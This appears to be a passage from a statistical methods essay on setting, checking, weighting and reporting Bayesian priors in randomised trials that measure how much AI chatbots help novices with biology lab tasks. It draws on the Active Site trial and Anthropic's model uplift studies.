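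Simulating whole trials also shows whether the planned analysis will work. Hong and colleagues originally registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare. They replaced it with Fisher's exact test before they knew which participants had used AI. Simulations at the superforecasters' rates would have produced many trials with only a few successes, so the team could have chosen the exact test from the start. The simulations would also have shown that the exact test has roughly ten percentage points less power at those rates.

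### Checking whether the results fit the prior

A prior for a success rate implies a forecast of how many people will succeed, called the prior predictive distribution. For a Beta(a, b) prior and an arm of *n* people, the probability of exactly *s* successes is

C(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* people from *n*, and B is the beta function. Prior-data conflict means that the observed count lies far out in a tail of this distribution. The table shows the chance of a count as low as the one observed, using the Beta priors built earlier from each group's medians.

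| Prior | Weight per arm | Five or fewer of 76 succeed without AI | Four or fewer of 77 succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10 | 60% | 21% |
| Superforecasters | 40 | 51% | 5% |
| Virologists | 10 | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Virologists | 40 | 0.1% | 0.0004% |
| Flat | 2 | 8% | 6% |

The virologists' priors conflict with the data at weights of both 10 and 40. The superforecasters' prior for the AI arm passes the check easily at 10 but is borderline at 40, so the result depends partly on how confident the analyst assumed the superforecasters were. Even the flat prior nearly fails, because under that prior about half of all novices would be expected to finish.

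No natural cut-off separates conflict from bad luck. A team could investigate any result to which the prior gave a probability below 5%, and prominently report a conflict if the probability is below 1%, as long as it sets these limits before the trial and checks both tails. Small trials rarely reveal a conflict. For example, if one of 12 people had succeeded with AI, the virologists' prior at a weight of 10 would have given an 8% chance of a count that low, which is above the 5% limit.

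The team should also check the prior for uplift separately from the success rates. Four of Active Site's nine successes on the core tasks were in the AI arm. If AI had doubled a low success rate, each success would have had about a 67% chance of being in the AI arm, and four or fewer of the nine would have been there 14% of the time. The data therefore don't conflict with the superforecasters' ratio of 2.0. With a fivefold uplift, four or fewer would have been there less than 1% of the time.

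When the results conflict with the prior, the team should first check that the experts and the trial addressed the same question. For example, an expert who had forecast virus production at Active Site's original pass mark would have been wrong about the supply of DNA rather than about novices. The team should then read the experts' written reasons. If most of the panel assumed that the chatbots would recommend the right DNA fragments, the participants' transcripts would show that this assumption had failed.

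The team should then publish the analysis with the original prior, report that this prior conflicts with the trial data, and include the result from a weaker prior for comparison. Replacing the original prior with one chosen to fit the data would count the same data twice. The panel can give a revised prior for the next trial.

### Protections to fix in advance

An analyst who decides how to handle a conflict after seeing the results will be tempted to keep the priors she likes. Three protections against this work better if the team registers them before seeing the results.

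**A cap on the prior weight.** With rare outcomes, the team should count imagined successes as well as imagined participants. One possible rule lets the prior contribute at most half as many successes as the team expects to observe. The panel's Beta(2.5, 12) contributes 2.5 successes. In an arm of 77 people, the panel's mean rate of 17% implies 13 successes, so the prior passes. In an arm of 12, the same rate implies only two, and the analyst would have to shrink the prior to about Beta(1, 4.8). The cap mainly protects readers from results based mostly on imagined successes. However, the fraction of one half is arbitrary, and a cap discards knowledge if the panel is good.

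The analyst mixes the experts' prior with a flat one, the **vague component**, and gives the experts' prior most of the starting weight. The next table shows the effect on Active Site's AI arm when the vague component starts with 20% of the weight.

| Experts' prior | Prior weight | Posterior mean without the flat component | Flat component's final weight | Posterior mean with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
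| Superforecasters | 10 | 6.4% | 6% | 6.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40 | 8.9% | 11% | 8.6% |
| Virologists | 10 | 9.2% | 67% | 7.3% |
| Virologists | 40 | 17.1% | 99.9% | 6.3% |

Adding a flat component barely affects a prior that fits the results and almost removes one that badly conflicts with them. The most overconfident prior, the virologists' at a weight of 40, loses nearly all its influence. The protection is much weaker in a small trial. With one success among 12 people, the flat component's share alongside the virologists' prior at a weight of 10 would grow only from 20% to 24%.

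The analyst should apply the mixture to both arms as a pair. If she mixes each arm separately, the data may remove the experts' prior from one arm and leave it in the other. For the virologists at a weight of 10, mixing the arms separately gives a ratio of 0.81, below both the 0.99 from their prior alone and the 0.82 from flat priors alone. Mixing them as a pair gives 0.88.

The registered plan should specify a flat or weakly informative prior, the panel's prior, a sceptical prior and an enthusiastic one, and the report should give the result under each. It also helps to report how much weight a prior needs before it changes the conclusion. For example, the imagined expert who expected 10% of novices to succeed without AI and 30% with it would move the estimated ratio above 1 if her prior counted for only about five participants per arm. Readers can then judge whether her opinion deserves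 that much influence.

### Different priors for design and analysis

The prior used to set a trial's size can differ from the one used to analyse its results. A design prior should describe what the organisers expect, including any optimism they can justify, because they are deciding whether the trial is worth their money. An analysis prior has to be acceptable to readers who may disagree with the organisers. A team could reasonably plan the trial with its panel's full prior, use a weakly informative prior for the main analysis, and report the posterior from the panel's prior as a second result.

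Interested parties who supply the design prior could influence a trial's result, even though that prior never enters the analysis. A design prior that exaggerates uplift leads to a small trial, which will probably find nothing significant. A developer who wants a reassuring result could therefore benefit from a panel that expects AI to help enormously. Nothing suggests that this happened at Active Site, but its planned gap of 21.6 points had the same effect on the trial's power.

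Developers and campaigners have information that a panel needs, so they should be able to submit evidence and criticise the questions. The design calculation could include their estimates, attributed by name, alongside other people's. The prior for the main analysis should come from people who don't make money from selling the models or raise it through fear of them. If the organisers can't find such people, they should publish a separate analysis for each interested side and use a weakly informative prior for the main analysis.

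Fixing the decision rule in advance also limits what an interested party can do later. Gupta and colleagues, a team of Amazon staff and outside specialists, argue that even a randomised trial is hard to interpret unless the team sets the threshold in advance. They distinguished preliminary signals from confirmed findings, and confirmed material uplift only for radiological attack plans. A Bayesian team can write a similar rule, such as "we will report material uplift if the posterior probability of a doubling exceeds 80%", and should name the prior in the same sentence.

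### How a prior ages

A prior for the AI arm describes particular models, so it starts to become outdated when developers release new ones. METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, independent of model releases, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. At that pace, a panel would need to revise its prior for every trial.

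The control arm's prior should stay accurate for longer, but it will also go out of date as people get better at finding information and AI writes more of the text on the ordinary internet. It may also become harder to keep AI out of the control arm. Four of the 76 control participants in Active Site's trial reported occasionally using AI tools, although excluding them did not change the trial's conclusions.

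It is hard to judge how quickly the prior for the AI arm goes out of date, because newer models don't always help people more in small trials. Anthropic asked PhD biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus and counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained.

| Help available | Participants | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
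| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The middle model did worse than its predecessor. With about ten people per group, the difference could be due to chance, and the Opus 4.5 group also had four days for the task instead of three. A panel that assumed steady improvement would have been wrong after one release but roughly right after two.

Later evidence is just as thin. In a June 2026 trial of Claude Mythos 5, five teams of three non-experts wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but Anthropic found critical gaps in every plan. With only five teams, almost any prior would outweigh the data. In September, biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, rated the newer model's uplift as equal or lower. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, which is sensible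 for a company managing its costs but would leave those models without trial data.

All of these studies measured written work or experts' ratings. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models, so a panel still has to judge how much of the progress carries over to laboratory work. It shouldn't use a number from another task instead. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the 95% interval around the 4.16-fold gain runs from 2.63 to 6.87, while Active Site's interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62. The type of user also matters, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

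### Carrying the 2025 data into a new trial

The Active Site data can also serve directly as a prior for the next trial. Suppose a team repeats the trial with 2027 models, and 12 of 77 people succeed with AI, while 5 of 76 again succeed without it. The control arm's tasks haven't changed, so the team adds the 2025 control data at full weight and gets a posterior mean success rate of 7.1%. For the AI arm, it can give the 2025 data full weight, quarter weight, or no weight.

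| Weight on the 2025 AI arm | Prior for the new AI arm | Posterior mean | Ratio to the control arm | Chance that AI at least doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Beta(5, 74) | 10.9% | 1.5 | 25% |
| One quarter | Beta(2, 19.25) | 14.2% | 2.0 | 51% |
| None (flat prior) | Beta(1, 1) | 16.5% | 2.3 | 65% |

The new results are the same in every row, but the chance of a doubling ranges from unlikely to probable. Giving the old data full weight is hard to defend here because it treats the 2025 and 2027 models as equally helpful. The conflict check also counts against this, since Beta(5, 74) gives only a 3% chance of 12 or more successes. Ignoring the old data is safer for the AI arm but discards what the first trial showed about novices, many of whom will still miss sessions or contaminate their cells.

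A discount is a reasonable compromise, although the factor of one quarter is only an illustration. The doctors in the childhood arteritis trial in effect chose a factor of about one sixth before they saw the older trial's results. Uplift experts can no longer choose a discount before seeing the Active Site trial's results, but they can choose one before the new trial's results are out.

Discounting the old result makes it less certain but leaves it centred near 5%, a limitation the table doesn't show. Most people expect newer models to help more, so the panel should state how far the centre has moved as well as how much weight the old data deserve. A team could measure part of the change directly by giving a third arm one of the 2025 models, if the developer still offers it. METR notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the team has recruited participants, though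 splitting them between more arms would reduce power.

### What to publish

Active Site registered its trial before participants started work, registered its statistical plan before learning who had used AI, and published its analysis code. But the paper's methods section gives no numbers for its weakly informative priors, so readers have to look for them in the code. An elicited prior needs a fuller account because readers can't reconstruct it from convention. Bojke and colleagues recommend a separate document with the full protocol and results if the main paper lacks space.

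To let a reader redo the analysis, the report should contain:

- the exact question, the pass marks, the list of models with dates, and whether safeguards were on
- how the organisers chose the experts, who declined, and each person's expertise and conflicts of interest
- the evidence dossier, with any sensitive annex described but withheld
- each expert's raw answers and reasons, without names, from before and after any discussion
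- the curve fitted to each set of answers, with its parameters, and any other curve that fits about as well
- the rule for combining experts, including seed questions, scores and weights if the team used them
- the joint prior for the two arms, its weight in each, and the way it links them
- the date on which the team registered the prior, and proof that this came before anyone saw the results
- the design prior, the assurance calculation and the reasons for the trial's size
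- the cap, the vague component, any discount on older data, and the limits for declaring a conflict
- the number of people who started and succeeded in each arm, for every task and for the whole sequence
- the prior predictive check, and the posterior under every registered prior
- the code, the random seed, and a dated list of every departure from the plan
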